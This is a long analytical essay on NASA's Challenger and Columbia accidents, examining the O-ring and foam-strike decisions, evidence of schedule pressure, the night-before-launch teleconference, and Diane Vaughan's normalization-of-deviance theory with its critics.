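The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day but met five times during Columbia's 16-day flight. At its meeting on 21 January, Ham said that she did not think much could be done about the foam and that she mainly wanted to be sure the reasons for flying after STS-112 had been good. If they were not, the next mission might have to wait. After reading Smelser's slides, she wrote to Dittemore that the "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She and Dittemore had both attended the review where that rationale was accepted.

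On 22 January Ham also asked the right technical question, which was whether foam was too light to cause dangerous damage, whatever the size of the piece. Austin replied with a capitalized "NO" and named the carbon panels among the most critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, whom managers treated as their tile expert, wrote that a large enough gouge at any of 200 to 400 places among the 23,000 tiles on the underside could destroy the vehicle. But he expected an ordinary gouge 8 to 10 inches long, because earlier strikes of this size had left gouges like that. Managers relied on his reassurance even though his expertise was in tiles and the foam might have hit carbon.

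The assessment team presented its results to the engineering support room early on 24 January. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater far outside its database. They concluded that their analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the support room, summarized this for Ham's team from memory, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but also said that he saw no problem if the foam had hit the carbon. Ham repeated several times that the result was a matter of turnaround, the work done between flights. Nobody asked how the assessment team had reached its conclusion, and the official minutes omitted the discussion.

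On 23 January, Mission Control e-mailed Columbia's crew about the strike so that reporters' questions would not surprise them. The flight director wrote that there was no concern about damage to tiles or carbon, although the team's analysis would not be ready until the next morning.

### The impact tests of 2003

After the accident, investigators ran the kind of test that would have helped most during the flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume II* (2003), they fired projectiles at tiles, fiberglass and carbon leading edges at the Southwest Research Institute, a contract laboratory that also modeled the impacts by computer. For the carbon tests, they used panels from the surviving orbiters, because the material had aged in flight much as Columbia's had, and mounted them in a full-scale section of wing.

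In the July 2003 shot that knocked out the 16-inch hole, the foam's weight and speed were very close to the investigators' best estimate for the real strike. The ice-based equation had therefore been more accurate about the carbon panels than the judgment engineers used to correct it.

One test could not prove that the same thing had happened to Columbia, and an earlier shot had only cracked a panel, so the result evidently depended on details of the impact. Four days after the July test, the investigators published an account of the accident that combined the orbiter's sensor data with an analysis of the wreckage and computer simulations (Spaceflight Now, *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board*, 2003). Because these sources agree, the conclusion is much stronger than it would be from the test alone. According to the findings printed by Spaceflight Now, NASA's tools, including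 Crater, were inadequate for judging debris damage before launch, in orbit or after it.

### How the evidence compared with the O-rings

NASA had measured O-ring damage to a thousandth of an inch, much more carefully than it measured foam damage. Inspectors counted the marks on every orbiter, but on many flights nobody knew how big the pieces of foam had been or where they had come from. A mark in a tile also did not show how close the strike had come to causing a disaster, since much depended on which tile it hit. The Board found that NASA had not properly analyzed the trends in the data it had.

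Thiokol's calculation of maximum O-ring erosion and its tests on cut rings were flawed, but they let reviewers compare one number with another. For foam, no one had set a maximum size for a piece or tested whether a carbon panel could withstand being hit by one. The team got a damage prediction from Crater only after Columbia had been hit, and did not believe it.

Mulloy and the assessment team each explained away an unwelcome result, Mulloy by pointing out that the 51-B ring had never sealed and the team by calling Crater conservative. Both explanations were probably correct as far as they went, but they did not answer the questions that mattered for the crews, which were whether a ring would seal on the next flight and whether a much larger piece of foam would stop where the model predicted it would not.

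Nobody at NASA stated a factor of safety for the wing. The closest thing to one before the flight was the safety office's 99 percent chance that the foam would stay on, which did not cover whether the orbiter would survive if it came off. One contractor wrote on 17 January that an analysis showed Columbia could get home safely once even if something had penetrated a carbon panel, but he did not say how large a hole the analysis allowed for. The O-rings' "factor of three" was wrong, but Thiokol had at least stated it in a form that Feynman and others could check. The best risk estimate for the heat shield was Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck's 1 in 1,000, but nobody cited it in the meetings and e-mails that the Board reproduced from Columbia's flight.

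## Evidence of schedule pressure in the two decisions

Launch plans, budgets and due dates show that NASA was in a hurry before both accidents. It is much harder to show that haste changed a particular decision, such as accepting damaged O-rings or falling foam. To show this, investigators had to rely on participants' memories or infer a motive from the timing.

### The flight rate before Challenger

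NASA had promoted the Shuttle as a routine and economical way to reach orbit, which required frequent flights. One early plan called for a launch every week. On 4 July 1982, when the fourth and last test flight landed, President Reagan made the Shuttle the country's main launcher for military and civil payloads. NASA declared the vehicle "operational", which the Rogers Commission thought wrongly suggested that flights would be as routine as an airline's. By 1985, NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, but the Rogers Commission doubted it could have flown all 15.

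Records kept for other purposes show the strain. By early 1986 NASA should have had 50,000 spare parts in stock, enough for 12 flights a year, but it had received only 32,000, partly because it had cut the budget for them. Mechanics made up for the shortage by taking parts from other orbiters, including 45 of the about 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last flight. Some contract workers at Kennedy were working 72 hours a week. Fatigue was a major cause of a mishap with the liquid oxygen supply that stopped the launch of 61-C on 6 January 1986, with less than five minutes to go.

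NASA also kept changing what each flight would carry. It was supposed to settle the cargo and engineering plans about eight months before launch, but only 60 percent of major changes came before that point, and more than 20 percent came in the last five months. When NASA added Representative Bill Nelson of Florida to the crew of 61-C, it moved Gregory Jarvis of the Hughes company from that flight to Challenger's last one, about three months before launch. Harold Draughon, who managed mission integration in Houston, told investigators that he was working on "chicken eggs" instead of rocket stages and that late additions took up more than half his time.

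The shortage of spare parts did not involve the booster joints or cause a seal to fail. The Rogers Commission wrote only that concern for the schedule "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". It found clearer examples of this elsewhere in the program.

The Centaur was a rocket stage with highly volatile propellants that the Shuttle was to carry in its cargo bay. Two Centaur missions had to launch in May or early June 1986 or wait a year for the planets to line up again. NASA planned safety improvements for a later military version but, because of the rush, did not approve them for the first two missions. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add them. This is good evidence that a deadline reduced a safety margin, because NASA reversed its decision once the deadline was gone, although the accident had also made it more cautious.

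The orbiter's brakes were another example of schedule pressure, because launches were too close together for anyone to learn much from one before approving the next. Challenger was due to make the first landing in Florida since an orbiter had blown a tire there in April 1985. Inspectors found major damage to the brakes from 61-C, the flight before Challenger's, but the manager responsible for the brakes did not hear about it until the day before launch and did not learn how bad it was until two days after the accident.

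The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) was more definite, concluding that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations" and that managers had put schedule and cost ahead of safety when they failed to redesign the joint. The committee also admitted that it, the rest of Congress and the White House had helped create the pressure. This admission is more credible than most because the committee had nothing to gain from it.

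### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The argument about cold came after the Mission Management Team called off the 27 January launch at 12:36 p.m. Eastern time because of crosswinds. The team then asked everyone whether they could launch within 24 hours, and nobody reported a problem with the boosters. When the team met again at 2 p.m., the forecast was for about 11 hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit. Its members discussed water drains, the fire suppression system and heaters for the orbiter, but not the O-rings.

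A NASA manager started the discussion of the O-rings. According to the Rogers Commission's chronology, Lawrence Wear of Marshall asked a Thiokol manager at Kennedy around 1 p.m. whether the company had any concerns about the cold. The question reached Robert Ebeling in Utah, who called the engineers together and telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site. McDonald sent back a forecast of 22 degrees before dawn and 26 at launch time. He told Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, because this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

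At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol and Marshall held a first, short call. Thiokol thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Shuttle projects at Marshall, understood this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Lovingood advised Reinartz to bring Marshall's director, William Lucas, into the next call and to warn Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager at Level II. Reinartz told Lucas about the call but, as far as he could recall, did not invite him. He did not tell Aldrich, and later confirmed to the Commission that keeping the matter from Level II had been his decision.

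The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. and connected Utah, Marshall and Kennedy. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and Lund then recommended against launching until the O-rings were at 53 degrees or warmer. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, asked Joseph Kilminster, his counterpart at Thiokol, for a recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

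Mulloy replied that nothing in the data changed the existing case for flying, which already assumed a joint with one dependable ring. Reinartz asked George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, for his opinion. Hardy said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but also that he would not launch over the company's objection. He later testified that he had said "somewhat appalled" and had been referring to how Thiokol interpreted some of the data.

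Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. Before Thiokol left the call, McDonald asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that the second ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the first. Hardy took this as an argument for launching. McDonald spent the next half hour arguing for a delay, so either Hardy misunderstood him or McDonald made his point badly.

The caucus in Utah lasted about 30 minutes. According to Roger Boisjoly, Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and again sketched the joint, and Boisjoly again showed his photographs. Each stopped when he saw he was not persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who ran the company's space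 division, made the final decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favor of launching and that nobody had asked him to help write the reasons for it.

Meanwhile, at Kennedy, McDonald was arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He understood that NASA had qualified the motor for 40 to 90 degrees. He said he could see why they objected to a 53-degree limit, but not why they would accept a launch below 40. Mulloy answered that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55. McDonald called that reasoning "asinine", because such a large mass of propellant would cool only a few degrees even after hours of extreme cold. He said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

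At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line. He said the cold was still a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. After the call, McDonald gave three reasons for stopping the launch: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and high seas that had forced the booster recovery ships toward shore. He was told these were not his concern, but that his points would be passed on as advice.

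At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich and discussed the ships and the ice, but not the O-rings. Lucas, who had known of Thiokol's concern about the seals since the previous evening, heard at 5 a.m. that it had been resolved in favor of launching. Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator at Level I, both said they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

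### What the participants said about pressure

The most quoted evidence of schedule pressure is a remark by Mulloy, usually given as "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Rogers Commission that the quote was out of context, but that he might have used some of those words. He said that the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a launch limit for joint temperature, that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, and that a limit of 53 degrees might keep the Shuttle on the ground until April.

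Mulloy had a point about the proposed limit, and McDonald's testimony shows that he saw its weakness too, although he opposed the launch. But by his own account, Mulloy was using lost launch dates as a reason to doubt a safety limit. He was also answering a broader question than the one he faced that night. Thiokol had first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, which did not require anyone to decide what to do for the rest of the winter.

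Thiokol's managers also may not have heard the remark. Mulloy could not remember whether he had made it during the caucus or afterward, and he knew of nobody outside Kennedy who had heard it. If he spoke while the line to Utah was muted, his words show his own thinking but could not have influenced Thiokol's decision. Hardy's remark did go out over the line. Lund said it made him wonder what he had missed, but Mason said it "didn't make that much difference" to him, and that managers were more used to such talk than engineers were.

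The participants generally denied that the schedule had determined the decision. Mulloy said that Thiokol itself had asked for the caucus and that nobody had ordered it to reconsider. Hardy described a full and professional discussion, much like those before earlier flights, in which anyone could speak. Lund and Mason remembered the managers' final review as calm and rational. Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol and Wear's question that afternoon support the denials. Mulloy had also accepted a delay before STS-9 so that NASA could replace a suspect nozzle.

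But all of these men had reasons to remember the evening as a technical disagreement. They were testifying about seven deaths, their careers were at risk, and Thiokol could expect claims for damages. Boisjoly's account also needs some caution, since he knew he had been proved right. He said he had felt that management was under great pressure to launch. When a commissioner asked where the pressure came from, Boisjoly could point only to the tone of NASA's comments and said he could not speak for the managers.

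Boisjoly's and Lund's accounts of the burden of proof are stronger evidence. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove "that we should not launch", the reverse of a normal readiness review. Lund, who had changed his vote, said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to Marshall, but that night it tried to prove that the motor would not work and was unable to. He added that he had not noticed the reversal until days later. Lund's explanation shifts some of the blame to Marshall, but in it he also admits a serious failure of his own. It agrees with the account of Boisjoly, who had opposed him a few hours before the launch, and with the recommendation itself, in which Thiokol treated inconclusive data as a reason to go ahead.

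Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved the cold joints would fail. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so an engineer who predicted that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly could show only that the cold made failure more likely.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The urging is well documented, but the Commission inferred the motive from the circumstances, and no Thiokol manager quoted in its chapter admits to it. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that contractors had a general incentive to accommodate NASA, because its contracts rewarded performance on cost and schedule more than safety. The Committee attributed the reversal to Marshall's reaction, which it said had led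 Thiokol's managers to discount sound technical concerns. This explanation assumes less about the managers' motives.

Managers' actions that night are in some ways better evidence of schedule pressure than their later statements. Winds of 50 knots had put conditions in the recovery area outside the launch guidelines, which in this case were only advisory. Mulloy told Aldrich that NASA would probably lose the boosters' main parachutes and the nose sections that held the smaller ones, and Aldrich decided to go ahead. He was willing to lose expensive hardware to launch that morning, although this does not show that he would have accepted a known risk to the crew.

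### The rumor about the White House

After the Challenger accident, the press reported rumors that somebody outside NASA had pushed for the launch. In one version, the White House wanted a live link with the crew during President Reagan's State of the Union address. The Rogers Commission questioned everyone with a key role in the decision, and all of them swore that there had been no outside pressure. Others with smaller roles said the same in sworn statements.

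Those denials came from people who had much to lose by admitting otherwise, so they are not conclusive on their own. But investigators also checked the crew's schedule, which included three live broadcasts, none connected with the speech. NASA did not schedule live broadcasts in the first 48 hours after launch, to give crews time to adjust. The Commission concluded that NASA officials had made the decision without outside intervention, and the evidence for that is good.

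The finding covers only intervention in this launch. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Commission wrote that the country's reliance on the Shuttle had put "relentless pressure" on the agency to fly more often. Mulloy would have known that a delay was unwelcome without a phone call. Diane Vaughan likewise treats production pressure as part of NASA's culture, according to a summary in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

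### The Node 2 deadline before Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA was working toward a February 2004 launch of Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, and several earlier flights had to go on time to meet that date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the wider pressure to shrinking budgets after the Cold War, which had led NASA's leaders to pursue efficiency throughout the 1990s.

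The deadline matters most for the decisions after STS-112, when managers gave the tank project an "action" to explain the foam loss instead of declaring an anomaly. If the next flight, STS-113, had slipped from November past early December, the station crew it was to bring home would have exceeded a 180-day limit in orbit, and Node 2 would have missed its date. The tank project's explanation was first due on 5 December, so waiting for it would have used up nearly all the time available, even if it had come on schedule and required no changes to the tank.

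This is strong evidence that managers had a motive for choosing the action, but it does not prove that the motive determined their choice. The Board wrote at the start of its chapter that the Node 2 goal "encouraged" managers to keep flying, but in its detailed discussion of the STS-112 decision it wrote more cautiously that the schedule "appears to have influenced" them. The Board gave first place to the habit of regarding foam as harmless, which was much older than the Node 2 deadline. The limit on the station crew's stay was also a legitimate reason to avoid a delay, and the dates alone cannot show how much it mattered compared with the desire to launch Node 2 on time.

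Several managers later called their acceptance of the reasons for flying STS-113 a serious error, but they said this after Columbia was lost, and it doesn't explain why they accepted those reasons at the time. Linda Ham's worry that the foam strike on Columbia's wing might delay the next mission is better evidence of schedule pressure, because she expressed it during the flight, before anyone knew how it would end.

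The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers' concerns during the flight lost out both to the belief that foam could not hurt the orbiter and to the need to keep on schedule. The evidence for the first reason is stronger. Managers said repeatedly that foam was not dangerous, and that belief would have been reason enough to refuse a request for pictures, even without a deadline.

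### How a deadline could use up a margin

A deadline can affect safety through the decisions people make about evidence. The two accidents provide support, to different degrees, for four ways this could happen.

The delay in investigating the foam loss on STS-112 is the best-documented example of schedule pressure. Managers assigned the investigation as an action instead of classifying the loss as an anomaly, so it did not hold up the next launch, and they moved its due date. The O-ring problem was similar but developed more slowly. The House Committee on Science and Technology noted that NASA chose a 27-month program to correct the joint and kept flying in the meantime.

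Deadlines also affect who bears the burden of proof. A countdown continues unless somebody stops it, so unresolved doubts favor launching, and on 27 January Thiokol's engineers had only a few hours to resolve theirs. Columbia's engineers faced a similar demand for proof when they had to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. But the shuttle was already in orbit, and the exchanges about the request don't show that the Node 2 date was the reason for the demand.

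Schedule pressure can also reduce the evidence available for a decision. The brakes from 61-C are the clearest case, because the Commission linked the gap in knowledge about them directly to the pace of flights. For the O-rings the link is weaker. Boisjoly told the teleconference that he had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber recovered its shape, but the small task force had not managed to produce it. The record shows that the work lacked people and attention. It is reasonable to think that the flight rate was part of the reason, but no document records a decision to give up the tests to meet a launch date.

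Schedule pressure may also limit what senior managers hear. Reinartz and Mulloy did not tell Aldrich about the teleconference, and the readiness documents for Columbia's last flight left out the foam loss on STS-112. Both omissions are certain, but the schedule's role in them is a guess. Mulloy said he regarded the O-rings as a Level III matter that had been settled at his level, with no launch rule broken. The Rogers Commission blamed Marshall's tendency to keep its problems to itself. Either could explain why Aldrich was not told, even without a deadline, though a deadline gave managers another reason not to reopen a question they thought was closed.

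### Poor communication or poor engineering

The Rogers Commission and the House committee agreed that the joint was badly designed and that both NASA and Thiokol had missed the warnings. They disagreed about management's main failure, and the Rogers Commission emphasized communication. It thought the launch would have been "highly unlikely" if the people who made the final decision had known about the O-rings' history, Thiokol's first recommendation and the engineers' continuing opposition.

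The House Committee on Science and Technology replied that the underlying problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years". It said that information about the joint had reached every level of Shuttle management and that nobody had proposed grounding the fleet. It agreed that Marshall should have told senior managers about the teleconference, but found no evidence that this would have changed the outcome.

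Some testimony supports the Commission. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit. Aldrich listed several ways the problem had bypassed his office. Marshall had dealt directly with headquarters during the summer of 1985, including on money for new booster casings to test the joint. Marshall also did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it sent him no anomaly reports about it. The House committee was therefore wrong if it meant that every important manager had understood the problem.

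Statements about what someone would have done are unreliable testimony, especially after a disaster. Lucas said he would certainly have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Yet he knew by 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had initially recommended against launching below 53 degrees, and he accepted Thiokol's signed telefax as settling the matter.

The ice on the launch pad is a rough test of the two views, because the warning about it did reach Aldrich. The Commission thought the decision-makers had not clearly understood the concerns of Rockwell, the orbiter's manufacturer. According to the House committee, Rockwell and the ice inspectors had properly explained that they could not predict where the ice would go after ignition. Aldrich approved the launch anyway, which the committee called imprudent. If its account is right, a contractor's uncertainty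 was not enough to stop the launch that morning, even when the program manager knew of it. A direct recommendation against launching would have been harder to dismiss, but by midnight Thiokol had withdrawn the only one about the O-rings.

The House committee's explanation better accounts for why the decision was left to a late-night telephone call. The committee commended the engineers for trying to postpone the launch, but pointed out that Thiokol had had a year of flight reviews since the cold launch of 51-C in which to ask for a minimum temperature. An engineer who asked for a limit in the summer of 1985 would have had months to defend it, without a countdown running.

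## Vaughan's study of the normalization of deviance and its critics

The Rogers Commission and the House committee disagreed about how management had failed, but both thought the people in charge should have known better. Diane Vaughan at first took a harsher view. In 1983 she had published a theory of organizational misconduct, in which competition for scarce resources pushes organizations to break rules, their structure gives them the opportunity, and regulators fail to stop them. She wanted a case from outside business, and NASA seemed to fit because the Commission had described budget pressure, broken rules and managers who overrode their engineers. She planned a single chapter on it, but the project took most of ten years and became *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a 500-page book in which she concluded that NASA's people had made a disastrous mistake while following the rules.

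### Why she dropped her first hypothesis

Vaughan needed rule violations to show misconduct, so she checked the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's written procedures. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalled that in the 13th month of the project she found that the rules had allowed all three, so she discarded her hypothesis and started over.

Vaughan came to think that the Commission had misread NASA's language. The commissioners were angry that Mulloy had "waived" the launch constraint, which they took to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra review. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the Shuttle too. A NASA document from 1981, before the first flight, explained that some risk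 would remain after every precaution and that engineers had to state whether they accepted it.

Vaughan's evidence included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by the Commission's investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the interviewees had never testified before the Commission. She worked through the decisions in order, comparing what people said after the accident with what they had written at the time. She put off interviewing the five key NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask them new questions, and the first interviews lasted four to eight hours each.

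Vaughan also explained how the Commission could have made an honest mistake. It had only a few months, relied on its investigators' briefings, and searched a huge archive by keyword, which separated documents from their context. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the Commission called the seven who had opposed launching to testify but none who had favored it.

Vaughan makes a strong case against deliberate wrongdoing, but her claim that nobody broke any rules goes further than the records support. Mulloy lifted the constraint because he thought the joint could survive more damage, but Marshall's rule required good reason to expect that no more would occur. He also never explicitly mentioned the constraint at the higher-level reviews. He followed the form of the waiver procedure, but it is doubtful that he met its standard.

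Vaughan also sometimes made the engineers' warnings sound milder than they were. She correctly noted that Leon Ray's 1977 memo called leaving the joint unchanged unacceptable, not the joint itself. But according to *The Challenger Accident*, Ray and Miller called the design "completely unacceptable" in January 1979, after oil had leaked past the O-rings in another pressure test. Ray had also objected to relying on shims, small clips that held the joint in position, but Marshall went on to rely on them and on larger O-rings.

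Vaughan argued that the word "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's 1985 memo did not alarm his readers because it was an official category, which NASA had assigned to more than 700 parts. That may explain their reaction, but Boisjoly also wrote that it was a "jump ball" whether a field joint would hold, and no official category covered that kind of statement about likelihood.

### The five steps

Vaughan reconstructed the booster decisions from 1977 to 1985 and found the same sequence again and again:

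1. A test or flight produced a signal of potential danger, such as a burned ring.
2. An official act acknowledged that the risk had increased.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence and ran tests and calculations.
4. Another official act accepted the risk.
5. The Shuttle flew.

The O-ring erosion on 41-B, in February 1984, went through all five steps in about two months. The signal was erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Marshall acknowledged the risk by opening a problem record on the field joint. Thiokol then argued from its cut-ring test that a ring could erode slightly more than the calculated worst case and still seal. Reviewers accepted the erosion on that basis, and the next mission, 41-C, launched in April.

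The 41-B decision also provided a standard for later flights, and by September Mulloy was comparing new damage with an "allowable" depth. Vaughan calls this process, in which the group redefined a departure from the design as normal, the normalization of deviance. The term doesn't mean that people stopped caring about safety or stopped doing analysis.

Vaughan rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because engineering analysis, as well as past success, had persuaded the group that flying was safe. She was right about what the group believed, but Feynman was criticizing the quality of their reasoning. Their calculations did not make that reasoning sound, because the margin they calculated was far smaller than the uncertainty in the erosion formula.

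### Three causes

Vaughan wanted to know why the sequence kept ending in acceptance, and she gave three causes that worked together.

She called the first the production of culture, meaning the shared beliefs that the booster engineers and managers developed as they worked on the same problem. The Shuttle was new and reusable, so they expected it to come back with some damage. The warnings were also hard to interpret. Sometimes engineers made a fix after a flight with damage, and several clean flights followed. Sometimes the cause looked like bad luck, such as a hole in the putty. Later, damage became so common that it seemed routine. Vaughan (1998) argued in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that the group might have recognized the danger if all the damage had appeared at once.

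The culture of production came from outside the group. NASA had inherited a demand for rigorous, quantitative engineering from the Apollo program. Congress and the White House added pressure on cost and schedule, and the growing use of contractors brought many more rules and much more paperwork. Calculations persuaded the engineers that the joint was acceptable, the cost of stopping flights discouraged further tests, and following every procedure reassured them that they had been careful. One manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive, while eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

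On this account, schedule pressure affected what seemed reasonable before anyone consciously weighed safety against a launch date. That could explain why witnesses denied the pressure so firmly. It also makes the claim hard to test, because people can't report an influence they didn't notice.

Structural secrecy, the third cause, is the way an organization's structure hides problems even when nobody intends to conceal them. Reviewers at the lowest level argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Senior managers and safety officials depended on the booster group for their information, so they could challenge only what it showed them.

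This explains much of what was missing from the reviews, but perhaps not all of it. Marshall evidently had Thiokol remove a sentence about cold from the August 1985 briefing, which looks more like a choice than an effect of summarizing.

Vaughan thought the same three causes shaped the teleconference before Challenger's launch. Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline because expensive preparations would begin at midnight, and they sent their charts without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts. There was no video link, so when Thiokol muted its line, nobody at the other sites could see that its engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people elsewhere expected the launch to be called off. Some participants had useful information but kept quiet because they thought they lacked the standing to speak.

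### Success as a reason to cut margins

In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), the organization theorists William Starbuck and Frances Milliken gave a simpler explanation. Repeated success makes people think future success is more likely. Engineers tend to add safety margin, while managers, who also answer for cost and schedule, come to see unused margin as waste. Managers trim it, and if nothing goes wrong, they trim it again, until there is a serious failure.

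Both theories describe a gradual loss of safety. Under Starbuck and Milliken's, managers would cut margins wherever things had gone well, even on parts that had never caused trouble, whereas Vaughan's sequence starts only when something goes wrong. NASA's cuts to the spare-parts budget and the weakening of the test rule for turbine blades fit Starbuck and Milliken's theory better. The O-rings fit Vaughan's better, because nobody set out to reduce the joint's margin. Hot gas damaged the rings, and the group had to decide what the damage meant.

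The theories also predict different behavior from engineers and managers. Starbuck and Milliken thought the two groups had partly conflicting goals, so engineers and managers would be expected to disagree as margins shrank. Vaughan found that the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had themselves prepared the charts in which the earlier damage was accepted. Her account fits the records of 1984 well, but by the summer of 1985 Boisjoly and Ebeling disagreed with their superiors inside Thiokol.

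Under Starbuck and Milliken's theory, a disaster should restore caution, at least until a new run of successes wears it away. Vaughan thought that replacing people after an accident would change little if their successors faced the same budgets, rules and reporting lines. The loss of Columbia after 87 successful flights is consistent with both views. But managers were already calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue in 1990, about two years after flights had resumed. This slightly favors Vaughan, because two years is fairly early for success to have worn away the caution that followed Challenger.

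### Applying the theory to Columbia

Vaughan warned at the end of her book that NASA was again under the economic strain that had preceded Challenger. After Columbia was lost, many people treated this as a successful prediction, but it was a fairly weak one because she did not say which part would fail or when. NASA's working engineers had put the risk at roughly one loss in 100 flights, so another accident was likely if the Shuttle flew long enough.

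Her theory then became part of the official explanation. Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, read her book about two weeks after the accident. Vaughan testified in April 2003, joined the staff that summer, and wrote Chapter 8 of the Board's report, "History as Cause: Columbia and Challenger" (Vaughan 2006, *NASA Revisited*). Gehman at first objected that history was "a scene setter, not a cause", but her draft persuaded him.

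The chapter argues that NASA treated both O-ring erosion and foam strikes as evidence that it could keep flying, because neither had yet caused a disaster. NASA came to see that record as a safety margin and used it to justify accepting more damage. Reviewers discussed both problems repeatedly and approved small fixes, but the engineers never fully understood their causes. The chapter traces these habits to the budgets and political promises that had shaped the Shuttle program.

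The foam record broadly supports this comparison. But the comparison was not an independent test of the theory, because Vaughan wrote the chapter herself and the Board's chairman had adopted her ideas early in the investigation. There were some safeguards, since the Board's investigators had gathered much of the evidence themselves and 13 people from several fields reviewed a draft of her chapter line by line.

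Columbia differs from Challenger in ways that matter for the theory:

- The booster group had analyzed erosion in detail, even if the analysis was poor. For foam, NASA often skipped that step and accepted the risk without a proper hazard analysis.
- Vaughan noted that NASA had defined tile damage as a maintenance problem before the Shuttle first flew. If so, managers did not gradually come to accept all of it, although they did downgrade foam strikes over time.
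- Columbia's managers departed from procedure, for example by not setting up a Tiger Team. The Board listed decisions outside the organization's rules among the causes of the accident, whereas Vaughan had blamed Challenger on conformity to the rules.
- When Vaughan testified, she had found no direct effect of production pressure on the Columbia decisions. An investigator's later report persuaded her that there had been one, but the evidence on the schedule is still weaker than the evidence that managers believed foam was harmless.

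### Individual responsibility and power

Before publishing the book, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the NASA and contractor staff she had interviewed. Most of their criticisms were minor and factual. Only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. She understood him to mean that she had explained events so completely by culture, politics and history that he seemed unable to act.

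Her account cleared several of the others of misconduct, so their agreement is not strong support for it. Boisjoly also had an interest in how people saw his role, but his objection has some force. The pressures made some choices easier than others but did not determine them, since people under similar pressures behaved differently. At Thiokol, McDonald kept arguing for a delay after Kilminster had agreed to launch, and Lund changed his position within hours although nothing about the organization had changed. During Columbia's flight, Hale and Austin tried to get pictures of the wing, and Ham ended the effort.

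Vaughan replied to the general charge by separating explanation from blame. She wrote that people must answer for the harm they cause, and that punishing them is appropriate. But she thought punishment would prevent little if the next person in the job faced the same conditions. She met the assumption that punishment would help in 2003, when a House committee member asked her whether criminal charges were called for after Columbia. Some people at NASA also wondered why replacing the engineers would not be enough.

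Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his work on accidents in complex systems, thought that Vaughan should have based her explanation on power rather than culture. In his view, managers used their authority to overrule engineers, and calling this a shared culture hides who had the final say.

Vaughan did discuss power, but mostly outside the launch decision itself. She blamed the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders for promising routine, cheap flights and for putting civilians aboard to promote the program. She also said NASA's managers had challenged Thiokol harshly enough to intimidate its staff. Yet she described the outcome of the teleconference as cooperative, with everyone conforming to the same culture.

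Vaughan's view better fits the earlier years, when engineers helped prepare the case for accepting erosion, but Perrow's better fits the night before the launch, because four managers reversed Thiokol's recommendation without their engineers. Vaughan's account explains why Thiokol had so little evidence to support a delay, but it is less convincing about why the managers withdrew the recommendation.

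### Problems that NASA did fix

Vaughan developed her theory from disasters and other failures, which is a problem because the conditions she describes are common. Most large organizations have budgets, deadlines and reports that get shorter as they go up the hierarchy. NASA had officially accepted some risk in every Shuttle part, and nearly all the parts worked. Showing that her three causes produce accidents would require knowing how often they are present when nothing goes wrong.

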